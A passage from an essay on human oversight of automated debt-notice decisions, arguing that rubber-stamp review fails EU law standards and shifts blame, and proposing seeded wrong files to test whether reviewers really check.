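If the department had responded to criticism by hiring 20 officers to approve the notices, each working 37.5 hours a week, they would have had two and a quarter minutes for each of the 20,000 weekly notices. An officer who saw only the student's averaged income would have approved her debt even with an hour to review it, because nothing on the screen would have been wrong.

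That arrangement probably wouldn't satisfy Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities advise that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and the court in the Uber case took a similar view. The arrangement also falls short of what Engin and colleagues require. It is what they call nominal oversight, in which a person formally reviews the outputs without the capacity or authority to contest them.

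The AI Act is less clear. It requires that overseers be able to override a system, but they may formally have that ability and never have time to use it. A regulator who checked only the job description, the training certificate and the override button could pass all 20 officers. The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons have a similar weakness.

A nominal approver can also make accountability worse. If a wrong debt comes to light, managers can blame the officer who signed it, even though she had no real chance of spotting the error. The people who wrote the averaging rule then escape attention. Someone should answer for a decision only if they had the power to change it.

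An agency could test whether its officers really review a program's recommendations by secretly adding files it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers catch. The rate at which they reject recommendations isn't enough, because a low rate could mean that they are careless or that the program is good. If the agency added 200 wrong files and the officers approved 190, it would have to give them more time and better information, or stop telling the public that a person checks every case.
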